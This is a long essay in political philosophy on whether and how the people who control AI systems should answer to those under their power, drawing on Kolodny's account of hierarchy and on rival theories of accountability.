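# Accountability of those who control AI to the people under their power

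## Unequal power and what can make it less objectionable

A small number of people decide how the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems work and what institutions do with them, and many more live with the results. Accountability, roughly the duty to explain oneself to others and face their judgment, is an old remedy for unequal power. Whether it suits this case depends on what is wrong with the inequality.

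In August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released a new model called GPT-5 and removed older ones, including the popular GPT-4o, for most users. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT at the time. Some who had built their work around GPT-4o or grown attached to its manner complained. Within about a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have it back. OpenAI's management made both decisions. Users had no vote in either, and the company could have ignored their complaints.

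An AI controller is an individual, such as Altman, who decides, alone or with a few others, how to build or deploy an advanced AI system, or how to use it on other people. Corporate controllers are the executives, directors and controlling shareholders of AI developers. They decide what a model will help with or refuse, who gets access and at what price, and when to withdraw a version. Governmental controllers are the officials who direct a state's use of AI, for instance to choose whom to audit, watch, refuse a benefit or target in war. Officials can usually compel people to do things, whereas a company can mostly only withhold or change a service.

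### The claim against inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny gives an account of what is objectionable about such positions. He starts from two kinds of claim that most political philosophers accept. People have claims to improvement, meaning that others should make their situation better where they can do so fairly and without undue burden. People also have claims against invasion, meaning that others must not use or damage their bodies, and perhaps their property, without consent or some other adequate justification. Kolodny adds a claim against inferiority, which is a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

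Kolodny's undated draft *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* describes a boss who has good business reasons to dismiss an employee and equally good reasons to keep him. Dismissal would not wrong the employee. The boss then tells him that he will lose his job unless he washes the boss's car. The employee has an option that outright dismissal would not have given him, so he is if anything better off, and nobody has touched his person or property. Most people still think the boss wrongs him. Kolodny's explanation is that the boss holds power over the employee for the sake of efficient production and has used it for a private purpose, which makes the employee the boss's personal subordinate.

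A similar case is easy to imagine with AI. Suppose a developer has no obligation to give a small firm access to its model, but the developer's chief executive offers access if the firm's owner stops criticising him in public. The owner has grounds for complaint even though the offer leaves them no worse off.

Kolodny makes the same point about the state. He argues that even if a state improved everyone's situation as far as fairness allows and used force only where force is justified, a concern would remain because it would still put some people above the rest (as summarised in Wilson's 2024 review of *The Pecking Order*).

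Inferiority can consist in unequal power, authority or regard. Power includes the ability to withhold goods from people or shape their surroundings, as well as the ability to harm them. Authority here means the ability to issue commands that others generally follow, whether or not anyone has a right to issue them. Regard covers respect, courtesy and willingness to serve a person's interests. What AI developers hold over their users is mostly the power to withhold goods and shape surroundings, which a theory limited to threats and force would not cover.

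The extreme cases are bondage and caste. In bondage, one identifiable person, a master, stands over another, while in caste there may be no single superior. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) counts each member of the higher caste as a superior, because each enjoys more power, authority or regard than members of the lower caste do. *Hierarchy and Anarchy* (Valliere, 2025), a dissertation critical of Kolodny, gives Kolodny's standard examples of caste, which are Brahmins and Dalits in India, and white and Black people in the American South during and after Reconstruction. Using a chatbot is nothing like bondage or caste, but the distinction is useful because AI can produce inequality in both forms. An executive has power over users, and people with a say in how AI develops have more power than people with none.

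### Why the complaint is against people

Kolodny holds that only natural persons, individual human beings, can be anyone's superior or inferior. In his workplace draft, he asks what it would mean to have equal or inferior status with Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble, and concludes that the question is a category mistake. A language model, like a corporation, is not a natural person. If users of an AI system have a complaint against inferiority, it is against the people who decide what the system does.

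The complaint remains when a group makes the decisions. Kolodny notes that when a family owns a slave collectively, the slave is subordinate to each member because of the power each has by belonging to the family. The directors of an AI company are in a position comparable to that of the family members, even if they all have equal votes. The complaint also remains when a controller's power works through a system's default settings rather than through orders. Kolodny argues in his 2025 replies that people have power over others if they have a greater opportunity to influence the material and symbolic frameworks within which they all live.

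This leaves room for complaints against companies and machines as such. If a hiring program wrongly rejects good applicants, those applicants have a claim to improvement against whoever could fix it, even if no hierarchy is involved. Kolodny argues only that this grievance differs from a complaint about hierarchy and has different remedies. A more accurate program would satisfy the applicants' claim, but a handful of people would still decide what the program looks for.

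Valliere thinks Kolodny gives up too much by focusing on individuals. He argues that states and firms are more than the sum of their offices, and that a reformer could correct every office separately while leaving the wider system of political or economic rank intact. This is a serious objection in the case of AI, where a few companies may together hold a position that none holds alone. It suggests that inspecting individual controllers is not enough, though it gives no reason to skip those inspections.

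### Tempering factors

Inequalities of power are common, and many bother nobody. Passengers take instructions from flight attendants, for example, and students from teachers. Kolodny explains this by tempering factors, which are features of an unequal relation that make it count less, or not at all, as objectionable inferiority. These factors reduce the inferiority itself rather than compensating for it in the way higher pay might compensate for a dull job.

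He calls six of these factors primary. An inequality is less objectionable if it is episodic, if it is limited to certain contexts, if it limits what the more powerful person can do or command, or if people can escape it without giving up much. It is also less objectionable if a higher level of decision-making regulates it and the parties are equals at that level, and if the parties are equals in some other recognised relationship, as a teacher and student are when both are citizens.

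The state fails nearly all of these tests. People's relations with it are ongoing and its reach is extensive. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) quotes Kolodny's description of its power as "final and inescapable". Finality means that there is no higher body to restore equality. Equal citizenship might offset the inequality, but the state defines citizenship, so equal citizenship cannot be taken for granted where a few people control the state. When officials use AI on citizens, they act within this unequal relation, and a well-designed AI system does not change the relation's character.

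For a widely used commercial AI system the results are mixed:

- **Episodic:** this mostly fails, since people use the same system day after day.
- **Limited in context:** this fails for a general-purpose system, which follows its users from the office to the school and the home.
- **Limited in content:** this holds in part. A developer cannot order its users to do anything, though it can decide what help they get.
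- **Escapable:** a subscriber can cancel. A person whose job application or benefit claim an AI system sorts has nothing to cancel.
- **Equalised at a higher level:** this holds only as far as law really binds the developer and citizens have an equal say over the law.
- **Offset by another equal relation:** an executive in San Francisco and a user in Chicago are fellow citizens. A user in Nairobi has no such tie.

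Defenders of AI companies are likely to argue that the companies' power is escapable. On Valliere's account of the book, Kolodny requires that people be able to leave the whole relation without falling into an equivalent one. He cites Marx's observation that a worker can quit an employer but not the employing class. Similarly, a user who moves from one leading developer to another has only changed controllers, though that has some value. Sharp makes the parallel point that freer migration would make particular rulers easier to escape, even though it would not free anyone from states altogether. Escapability also depends partly on institutional design. Rules that let users take their records and customised tools to a competitor would temper a developer's power in the same way, but only while competitors exist.

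Kolodny adds secondary factors for cases where the primary ones are not enough. He designed them for offices that societies have reason to keep even though the inequality is large and lasting. Valliere lists eight secondary factors and cites pages 125 and 126 of the book for the two that concern accountability.

| Secondary factor | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impersonal Justification | The unequal position serves reasons that do not depend on its holder's own interests or attachments, at least as well as any alternative and better than any more equal one. |
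| Least Discretion | The holder exercises no more discretion than those reasons call for. |
| Equal Application | The holder's decisions bind or affect the holder as much as they do everyone else. |
| Upward unaccountability | Those subject to the power do not have to account for themselves to those who hold it. |
| Downward accountability | Those who hold the power must account for its use to those subject to it. |
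| Equal Influence | Each person subject to the power has as much opportunity as any other to influence its use. |
| Equal Consideration | The institution treats those subject to it equally and does not discriminate. |
| Equal Citizenship | People's influence is meaningful as well as equal, and their treatment good as well as equal. |

Sharp divides the secondary factors into vertical ones, which keep subjection to an institution from becoming subordination to the individuals who run it, and horizontal ones, which preserve equality among citizens. Both accountability factors are vertical by that description. Downward accountability, the more familiar one, means that controllers must explain themselves to the people under their power. Upward unaccountability means that those people do not have to explain themselves to the controllers. It gets less attention, and AI makes it harder to maintain,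 because a developer can keep records of what its users ask and a government can use AI to watch far more people than its officials could watch on their own.

Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion work by separating an office from the person who holds it. If an executive withdraws a model solely because it is too expensive to run, and the position exists to act on reasons such as cost, users are subject to the office. If the executive withdraws it to spite a rival who depends on it, they are subject to the executive personally. But in practice the two decisions can look identical from outside.

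In his 2025 replies, Kolodny simplifies the scheme and adds two thresholds. Once an inequality of power or authority reaches the lower threshold, people have a complaint unless Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion hold. His examples are flight attendants and professors. Above the higher threshold, which at least the upper levels of the state reach, the power must also be subject to Equal Influence. Governmental AI controllers near the top of a state are therefore above the higher threshold. Kolodny does not say where corporate controllers fall. A company whose chatbot has several good rivals seems closer to the professor, but that comparison is hard to defend for a company whose system people need in order to work, study and deal with public offices.

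Kolodny's simplified scheme omits accountability. He says that the full story would be more complex, so the omission is not evidence that he has abandoned it. But the omission leaves unclear whether accountability tempers inequality in its own right or only by helping to secure the other factors.

### Domination as a rival diagnosis

Republican political theory, whose leading contemporary defender is Philip Pettit, instead locates the wrong in domination, which a person suffers when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is ever used. On this view a company can dominate people too, and a powerful party that never interferes still dominates if only its own inclination restrains it. Kolodny's workplace draft objects that domination so defined is unavoidable, because any body strong enough to check the dominator could also interfere, and if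 everyone else joined forces against one person, no checking power would remain. He also thinks the definition misses the car wash case, where the boss adds an option and interferes with nothing. Wilson regards the challenge as serious and notes that republicans know of it. For AI, the two views disagree most sharply about a controller who behaves well. The draft says that an inequality is unobjectionable if the more powerful party in fact acts for impersonal reasons and with no excess discretion, while a republican would ask what happens if that party has a change of heart. Kolodny's later thresholds reduce this disagreement, because above the higher one good conduct is no longer enough.

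### Does the claim against inferiority need a deeper ground?

Sharp admires Kolodny's book but doubts that Kolodny has explained why hierarchy is objectionable in itself. Claims to improvement rest on a recognisable interest in a flourishing life, whereas Kolodny names no comparable interest behind claims against inferiority. Sharp adds that claims against inferiority group together quite different things. Being subject to another's power and receiving less regard than one's neighbours are both unpleasant, but it is unclear why they should be one kind of wrong, or why the same factors should make both less objectionable. He says he does not know what the missing explanation would look like, and suggests that it might lie in what hierarchies do to people's agency or in the respect that people owe each other.

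Kolodny's defence is the breadth of the case. In a 2024 summary of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny calls the argument "ultimately cumulative": fair distribution and natural rights alone cannot explain a range of familiar convictions, including some about corruption, discrimination and democracy, but an objection to hierarchy can. Anyone who rejects that objection has to explain the convictions some other way or give some of them up. This is a respectable form of argument, and few people will want to give up the belief that officials should not take bribes. But it shows at most that explaining the convictions requires something beyond improvement and invasion. It does not show that a single, basic claim explains them, so Sharp's objection stands on this point.

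The dispute affects what accountability for those who control AI should achieve. If hierarchy is bad only for its effects, the people under their power would have no grounds for complaint as long as a panel of experts kept the controllers honest and produced good results, even if those people never heard from the panel. If inferiority is a wrong in itself, it also matters whom the controllers answer to, and the panel might only add another set of superiors.

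What does accountability to the people under a controller's power add beyond what the other tempering factors can achieve, and what does it need in order to last? People in power have often put up with being questioned partly because they needed the people below them to work, pay taxes and fight. Sufficiently capable AI could remove much of that need.

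## What it means to be answerable to someone

People who call an AI company unaccountable may mean that it hides what it does, that it ignores its users, or that nobody can impose consequences on it for the harm it causes. Accountability is a relation, so describing it fully requires specifying who answers to whom, for what, by what standard and with what possible consequences. A chief executive can be accountable to investors for revenue, or to a court for a breach of privacy law, without being accountable to users for how a chatbot treats them.

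The word "accountability" now suggests rulers answering to citizens, which almost reverses its earlier meaning, according to Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (2006). His history of the term begins in 1085, when William I ordered the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, which his agents assessed and listed in the Domesday Books. With AI, accountability can still run in either direction. A developer that stores what its users ask for, and can suspend them for it, is closer to William's position than to that of a minister answering to parliament.

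### Three definitions

In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), Robert Keohane quotes political scientist Andreas Schedler's 1999 definition of accountability. A is accountable to B when A has to inform B about A's decisions, justify them, and suffer punishment for misconduct. Schedler calls the duty to inform and justify "answerability" and the punishment "enforcement". Answerability means owing someone an account and having to respond to their questions and judgment. Enforcement works through sanctions imposed on a power-holder after an adverse judgment.

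Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" in order to include rewards and informal effects, such as the damage a televised hearing can do to a career. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

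Staffan Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of the term, looked for what nearly all of them share, and arrived at five conditions: someone who gives an account, a domain that the account covers, someone who receives it, the recipient's right to demand information and justification, and the recipient's right to punish a failure to supply them. The recipient must therefore be able to punish silence or evasion. Lindberg does not require a power to punish the conduct itself, though such a power strengthens the recipient's position.

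Definitions of accountability differ in how they treat ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, so on Schedler's definition they provide answerability without enforcement. Bovens counts an ombudsman as an accountability forum because its findings can be very effective in securing redress. Lindberg also counts it, but because it can go to court against an office that withholds information. If a state created an ombudsman for people whom AI systems had ranked or refused, Bovens's test would be whether its reports had consequences, and Lindberg's would be whether a developer could ignore its requests for information without penalty.

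The definitions also differ on whether the recipient must have given the actor power. Bovens says this is not required, since courts and professional associations hold people to account without having appointed them. Lindberg's five conditions are compatible with that view, but he calls the recipient a principal, and his timeline starts with the principal transferring decision-making power to the agent. The ombudsman, one of his own examples, transferred no such power. Users of AI systems have not transferred power to developers either, so a definition that requires this transfer would exclude them as recipients.

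Lindberg adds two preconditions compatible with any of these definitions. The actor must have some discretion, because otherwise they have no decisions to justify. An engineer who carries out a detailed instruction, for example, is poorly placed to explain why the company gave it. There must also be some standard of acceptable conduct, and in AI the standards are often unsettled. People disagree, for instance, about how much notice users deserve before a company withdraws a model they depend on.

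### Tribunals and principals

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) distinguishes two kinds of accountability by who sets the standard. Forensic accountability means being liable to have a tribunal assess one's actions under an established norm. His classic case is the trial of a tyrant or kleptocrat. Agent accountability is a duty that an agent owes to a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.

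Waldron gives the example of an estate agent who is arranging a house purchase for him and may hold a power of attorney. Waldron is entitled to a full account of what the agent has done and is doing, and he can dismiss the agent if he judges it adversely. He does not have to prove that the agent broke a rule. He decides for himself what counts as good service, even if he gave no instructions beforehand. A defendant in court, by contrast, answers to the law rather than to the judge or the prosecutor, who have no claim on the defendant comparable to a client's claim on an agent.

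The estate agent also has to make the account understandable. He may not leave his client to find out what he has been doing and make sense of it herself. Lawyers and accountants owe their clients the same effort, and Waldron regards it as part of being accountable, not just a useful preliminary. He concludes that if officials are the people's agents, they owe the people an explanation they can follow, so voters' ignorance is at least partly the officials' failure, though political scientists often treat it as the voters' problem. A developer that owed its users this kind of account could not meet that duty with a technical document that only its competitors could understand.

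A person can be answerable to someone who does not suspect him of anything. A client who is right to trust her estate agent completely can still ask what he is doing, because it is her house and her money. Waldron says that officials likewise owe the people an account of even their wisest conduct.

Waldron distinguishes agency from trusteeship. A trust has a settlor who sets it up, a trustee who manages it and a beneficiary for whose good it exists. The beneficiary is mostly passive and can call the trustee to account only through a court, on terms the settlor laid down. Waldron compares this to the Venetian republic, where everyone accepted that government was public business and the senate scrutinised officials, but ordinary members of the public had no active right to demand an account. A company that declares it is building AI for the benefit of humanity has made, at most, a trustee's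 promise to humanity as beneficiary. The promise gives no one outside the company a right to demand an account of its work.

### The dispute over sanctions

The political scientist James Fearon thinks it is confused to speak of accountability without sanctions. In a passage that Waldron quotes, he writes that such talk "blurs accountability with moral responsibility" and does not fit ordinary usage. Bovens agrees that some possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information. Keohane gives the extreme example of Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, although a member who demanded an account from him would not have lived long.

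Waldron replies that an agent owes his principal an account whenever she asks, for whatever reason, because he is conducting her business. He is not entitled to wait until his job is at risk before explaining himself.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible, not that anyone intend to use it. On Waldron's own definition, the account enables the principal to sanction or replace the agent if she sees fit. A client who is happy with her estate agent can still dismiss him, so everyone in this debate can call him accountable. The two sides disagree about a client who has lost that power, for example because she has signed a contract she cannot end and no court will help her. Waldron's reasoning implies that the estate agent still owes her an account, because the house and the money are still hers, while Fearon's implies that she has only a moral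 complaint.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands for its justification, though there may be nobody in a position to make them. (Smith also calls this "answerability", in a wider sense than Schedler's.) By contrast, the estate agent owes an account to the client with the unbreakable contract in particular, and she has the standing to ask for it. Waldron's idea therefore remains distinct from moral responsibility even without sanctions, and Fearon's charge of blurring fails.

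His appeal to ordinary usage is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone would say that Stalin was accountable to the Supreme Soviet. It seems clearest to say that a person in Stalin's position owes an account but that nobody holds him to it. This wording leaves open whether an account that nobody can enforce benefits the people to whom it is owed.

Moral responsibility and accountability also differ in practice. Suppose a job applicant never learns that a faulty program rejected her. The executive who knowingly approved the program is morally responsible for that decision, since it makes sense to demand a justification for it. But the executive is not accountable to her in any working sense, because she does not know there is anything to ask about.

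### What accountability is often confused with

Transparency is the most common substitute for accountability, but Bovens treats it only as an important precondition. An agency's annual report begins to work as an account only when some forum takes it up and questions the agency, which may never happen. Keohane quotes a maxim that the questioners must hold the initiative, and a company that picks the topics of its own safety report keeps the initiative. A law that requires developers to publish safety reports and fines them for false statements is a harder case, because it makes them accountable to the regulator for the honesty of their reports. But a developer that truthfully describes a reckless decision has complied with the law without having to justify the decision to anyone.

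Responsiveness means giving people what they want. Lindberg points out that a leader who did only that would have no discretion left and nothing to answer for. OpenAI was responsive when it restored GPT-4o after users complained, but it is harder to say whether it was accountable. Altman chose to take questions about the withdrawal in a public Reddit session the day after GPT-5 came out, though users could not have compelled him to appear or answer. Still, subscribers could cancel, and a company that fears cancellations faces a consequence of some sort. Whether that is enough to make it accountable depends on whether market pressure can do the job of a duty to answer.

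*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) distinguishes accountability from prior control by contrasting an American president's veto, which stops a bill from becoming law, with impeachment, which judges an official for past conduct. The paper counts only impeachment as accountability, because accountability always operates after the fact, though the prospect of a sanction may deter people beforehand. Bovens also calls accountability retrospective, but he lists a forum's power to block or amend decisions among the possible consequences. The two views differ over a public agency that must approve each new AI model before release. If the agency tests the model and decides on the results, it is exercising prior control. If it refuses approval because the developer concealed problems with its last model, it is also judging past conduct and penalizing the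 developer for it. The distinction matters where an AI system could do irreversible damage, since a judgment after the fact comes too late for those already harmed.

### In what sense are users principals?

A shareholder can say to a chief executive roughly what Waldron says to his estate agent, "This is my money and you are managing it for me." Users cannot say this because they did not appoint the executive, and neither can an applicant whom an AI system ranks, who did not appoint anyone.

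In Waldron's description of a patrimonial monarchy, a king who regards the realm as his own property may have duties to care for his people. His sheriff answers to him for neglecting those duties, but neither the sheriff nor the king answers to the people as their agent. In much the same way, a product manager at an AI company may answer to an executive, and the executive to a board, for treating users badly, without any of them answering to the users.

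Users are principals in one narrow sense. When someone asks an AI system to book a flight or draft a contract, the system carries out that person's business, sometimes in that person's name. Waldron's reasons for requiring an account apply to that task, but not to the company's decisions about what the system will refuse to do or when to retire it. Those decisions give controllers most of their power.

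Grant and Keohane get around the problem by separating two models of accountability. In the delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it. They may act as agents who carry out a principal's wishes or as trustees who use their own judgment within an office. In the participation model, people with power answer to those affected by their actions. Those affected may instruct their representatives closely or let a leader act freely and then judge the results.

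Elections satisfy both models, because voters both authorise a government and live under it, so democracies seldom have to choose between them. Grant and Keohane give the World Bank as an example of a body that does have to choose. Its officers answer to their supervisors and ultimately to the states that created it. Its critics call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people whom its policies affect. Each side is right, but under a different model. Arguments about AI companies go wrong in the same way when an executive says the company answers to its board and a critic objects that it does not answer to its users.

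Under the delegation model, an AI company answers mainly to its shareholders. The participation model gives users and bystanders a claim to hold the company accountable, even though they delegated nothing to it. Grant and Keohane do not regard the lack of delegation as an excuse for avoiding accountability. States and multinational firms acquired their power without authorisation from anyone remotely representative of the world's population, so an observer who looks only for delegated power will overlook them.

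Deciding who counts as affected is a serious problem for the participation model. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough to qualify, everyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. The people subject to a state's laws form a fairly clear group, but there is no such group for a company with users in most countries, and advanced AI could affect nearly everyone.

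One possible repair is to ask who is subject to an organisation's power rather than who is affected by it. Grant and Keohane suggest that the affected might in some cases be those who fall under an organisation's rules. Kolodny's claim against inferiority fits this approach, since it belongs to people who are under someone's power. A household whose electricity bill rises because of a new data centre is affected by an AI company but not subject to it, while an applicant whom the company's model screens is subject both to the company and to whoever decided to use the model on her. The distinction is not sharp. A translator who loses her trade to AI has suffered more than most users ever will, but it is hard to say whether she is subject to the company's power or only affected by it.

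Even a well-defined group of users could not easily act as one principal. Waldron discusses a version of this objection from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a people cannot act together except through its sovereign, and so cannot hold the sovereign to account. Waldron answers that a ruler can owe an account to each person individually as well as to the people as a group. This answer works for individual grievances, such as a wrongly closed account or a mistaken refusal of a benefit, but less well for general policies. Waldron and his wife would need a procedure for settling disagreements before they could replace their estate agent, and democracies use elections partly for this purpose. Users who disagree about what a model should refuse have no comparable procedure.

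A more ambitious argument is that advanced AI has become public business, whoever owns it. Waldron recounts how subjects came to see the affairs of the realm as their own, though kings insisted otherwise. Charles I still denied on the scaffold that the people had any share in government. But subjects could not decline to use the realm, and private investors did not pay to build it. The comparison becomes stronger only as people lose the practical option of living without a company's AI system.

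### Who holds the mechanisms

Grant and Keohane (2005) list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, most of which also apply to AI companies.

| Mechanism | Who holds it in their list | Counterpart for an AI company | Do the people affected hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Executives, over their staff | No; management does |
| Supervisory | States, over multilateral bodies | Regulators, over the company | No; states do |
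| Fiscal | Funding agencies | A state that funds the company's work | No; states do |
| Legal | Courts | Courts that hear claims against the company | Partly; they can start a case where the law lets them sue |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Investors and customers | Partly; customers do, bystanders do not |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other developers | No; peers do |
| Public reputational | Peers and the diffuse public | The press, users and the wider public | Yes, but loosely and without any organisation |

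Shareholders have more ways to hold a company accountable than the table shows. In his earlier article, Keohane counts boards of directors as a form of supervisory accountability, so shareholders can act through a board as well as by selling their shares. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm but harms outsiders. Lindberg adds that users lack shareholders' powers and want many different things, whereas shareholders have a common interest in profit. A company may therefore be strictly and constantly accountable to its shareholders in ways that do nothing for the people under its power.

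Grant and Keohane class market, peer and reputational accountability as forms of participation, but the participants are often not the people affected. Customers take part in the market mainly by leaving. Keohane concedes that demands for explanation may play little part in that process, so market accountability provides little answerability even when losing customers hurts the firm. It also depends on visibility. Grant and Keohane find that firms with brand names to protect, such as Nike during the campaign against sweatshops, are more exposed than anonymous ones. By that reasoning, the maker of a famous chatbot has more to fear from public anger than a little-known firm that supplies screening software to employers, though the people screened may have the stronger complaint.

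Courts give affected people a firmer kind of accountability, called forensic accountability, because a company must justify itself there in terms of formal rules. But a claimant who cannot point to a broken rule gets no answer, however badly the company has treated her.

Reputation can matter even where every other accountability mechanism is missing. Keohane's example is the United States Supreme Court, whose justices serve for life and answer to no electorate. Because they have to publish reasons for their decisions, a devastating critique of an opinion can be a sanction. An AI executive has no general duty to publish an explanation of why a model changed, so critics often have only the outcome to assess.

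The list leaves out elections, an important mechanism for holding officials accountable for a state's use of AI. Keohane's 2003 article included electoral accountability, but the 2005 article dropped it because there is no global electorate. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that uses AI to deny them benefits, a power that users don't have over a company's management. Foreigners don't have this power either, whether they are visa applicants rejected by an AI system or villagers abroad whom a system marks as military targets. The officials responsible may answer scrupulously to their own voters, who may well approve of how the foreigners are treated. Grant and Keohane warn that mechanisms that make a government responsive to its citizens can work against outsiders.

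## Why answering to the less powerful could reduce inferiority

Suppose an AI system wrongly stops Ana's and Ben's disability payments, and a panel of experts later finds both errors and restores the money. Ana could question the official in charge of the system and vote against the government that appointed him. Ben, a foreign resident, could do neither. They end up equally well off, but on Kolodny's view Ben may have a complaint that Ana lacks.

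Kolodny lists downward accountability among the factors that temper inequality, but listing it does not explain why it works. Answering to people might give them a power of their own over the official. It might acknowledge them as people whose questions deserve an answer. Or it might be part of an arrangement in which the public controls the official and each member has an equal say. These explanations call for different institutions, so it matters which is correct.

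An extreme case helps to test these arguments. Suppose a master rules a million bondsmen. When he dies, they elect the next master, with one vote each, who rules them for life. They are still bondsmen, even though the vote was fair. An argument that implies the election removed their complaint is wrong or incomplete.

### A power over the powerful

On the simplest view, unequal power is objectionable because one person can do a great deal to another, who can do little in return. Accountability gives the weaker party the right to demand an explanation from the stronger, and to punish her for a bad one. That right is itself a power over her, so it makes the relation less unequal and, on this view, less objectionable.

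This is why sanctions matter. A client who cannot dismiss her estate agent has no power to offset his power over her, even if he still owes her an account. It also matters who holds the sanction. A regulator that can fine an AI developer has power over its executives, but the users it protects have none unless they can get the regulator to act.

The bondsmen's votes do very little to offset the winner's power over them. If there are two candidates and every pattern of votes among the other bondsmen is equally likely, one bondsman's vote has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result. That chance shrinks to almost nothing once one candidate has a clear lead. Yet the winner will control most of what the bondsman does until one of them dies.

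No master could force a million bondsmen to work if they all refused, but people who could jointly overpower a ruler may have no way to do it. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects who sustain a despot through their taxes and obedience must be able to stop. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) rejects this inference because each subject obeys expecting the others to obey, and there is no plan under which each could expect the others to stop. An election supplies such a plan and so gives voters a collective power that numbers alone do not, though the bondsmen can use it only once per master.

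The counterweight argument therefore supports accountability only as far as people can impose real costs, repeatedly, and have some way of acting together.

### Standing to demand an answer

Another argument concerns respect. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines that a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad, which would give the man, or anyone else who could help, a reason to end it. You could also demand that he move. That demand presupposes that you have the authority to make it and that he is answerable to you. If he accepts the demand, he acknowledges your authority.

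Rainer Forst applies a similar idea to institutions in *The Right to Justification* (2012). He argues that people subject to a rule are entitled to reasons for it that are reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that no one may claim a privilege they deny to others, and generality means that no one may ignore the objections of anyone affected. A ruler who governs well but offers no such reasons looks after his subjects without treating them as people who can judge what he does.

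Kolodny counts unequal regard as a form of inferiority. If officials owe explanations to some people and not to others, the others receive less regard. Owing a person an account acknowledges her authority to ask for it, so it reduces this inequality of regard even if she never asks and never gets a better outcome. Joyce (2020), in *Relational Equality*, defends the related view that answerability and mutual accountability are among the norms that suit people who live interdependently and can respond to reasons.

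Wilson gives another reason to care about recognition, arguing that equal regard and courtesy assure people that others will not try to subordinate them. He adds that people need this assurance to last because they are vulnerable and their lives extend over time. An official who regularly explains herself gives people some basis for this assurance, since they can compare what she said with what she later did.

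Kolodny gives this kind of standing less weight. In his 2025 replies, he answers the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who connects domination with being denied equal status as a voice worth hearing. He points out that a learned slave might be well worth hearing and still be plainly inferior in other respects. A master could explain every household decision to such a slave while still owning him.

In the bondsmen's case, too, recognition reduces unequal regard but does very little about unequal power. If the elected master holds a weekly assembly where he takes any question and answers honestly, that is a real improvement in how he regards them. But he still decides where they live and how long they work, and the assembly gives them no more control over either.

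The answer also has to come from a person. If only individuals can be superiors, as Kolodny maintains, then only an individual can acknowledge someone as an equal. An automated reply to a rejected applicant might contain the same information as a letter from the executive who approved the screening program, but the executive would not have acknowledged the applicant as an equal by letting the program send the reply.

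Drawing on Forst's later work on power, Valliere raises the problem that accepted justifications can support a hierarchy by preventing people from thinking and judging as equals. If an AI developer largely determines how people talk about its products, including what they count as a harm, it could answer every question its users ask while the most important questions never occur to them.

### Popular control of officeholders

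Kolodny's own defence of representative government relies mainly on control. The argument, which Wilson and Valliere both reconstruct, goes as follows:

1. If a higher body sufficiently controls an officeholder, the people subject to her are ultimately subordinate to whoever can influence that body, and not to her.
2. In a democracy the higher body is the People, meaning the citizens acting together.
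3. Only individuals can be superiors, so no citizen is inferior to the People as a body.
4. Each citizen has as much opportunity as any other to influence what the People decide, so none is superior to another through the People.
5. No citizen is therefore subordinate to the officeholder as an individual.

The equality in step 4 is essential. Valliere gives the example of a slave whose master is subject to an emperor who limits what masters may do. The slave has no influence over the emperor, while advisers and courtiers presumably have some, so the emperor's control over the master only shifts the slave's inferiority to a higher level.

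Kolodny distinguishes three kinds of control. Occupancy control is the ability to decide who holds an office, and it is greater if one can make that decision often. Regulative control is the ability to constrain or overrule the officeholder's decisions soon after she makes them. Directive control is the ability to tell her what to do. It is strongest when she only works out the details of her instructions, has little discretion even about those details, and can expect new instructions at any time.

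Voters have indirect occupancy control over the official whose AI system stopped Ana's payments, because they elect the government that appoints him. They have some regulative control if their representatives can reverse his decision to use the system. They have directive control if the governing party promised that no machine would refuse a claim without human review, and he follows that instruction.

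The bondsmen have an equal say in choosing their master, but they almost entirely lack the control in step 1 because they cannot then instruct, overrule or replace him. Kolodny also requires people to keep their opportunity for influence over time. According to Valliere, someone who gives it up for good does not meet this requirement, even if they consent freely. The influence must also be positive. If the bondsmen drew the next master's name from a hat, their influence would be equal only because none of them had any.

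If the bondsmen gain yearly elections, the power to overrule the master, and candidates who keep their promises, it becomes harder to call the winner a master. But their control over him does not settle what he may use them for. If a majority lets him put everyone to work on his private estate, the office no longer serves impersonal reasons, and we need Kolodny's other factors to explain what is wrong. A majority could also vote to work a minority to exhaustion, and the minority would have complaints about their treatment however much influence they had.

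Even the claim that they have an equal share is open to question. For formal procedures such as voting, Kolodny counts two people's influence as equal if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Pettit points out that members of a permanent minority could pass this test and still lose every vote, because the test ignores how people actually vote. Kolodny concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. He also thinks equality of informal influence, such as the ability to persuade others, might demand far more.

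#### How much control is enough?

Wilson thinks it is unclear, perhaps unavoidably, how much control is needed, but he thinks the standard is demanding. It seems to him to call for short terms of office, large assemblies and a strong expectation that officials follow their constituents' instructions. Those arrangements fit poorly with the independence Kolodny wants to allow judges and central bankers.

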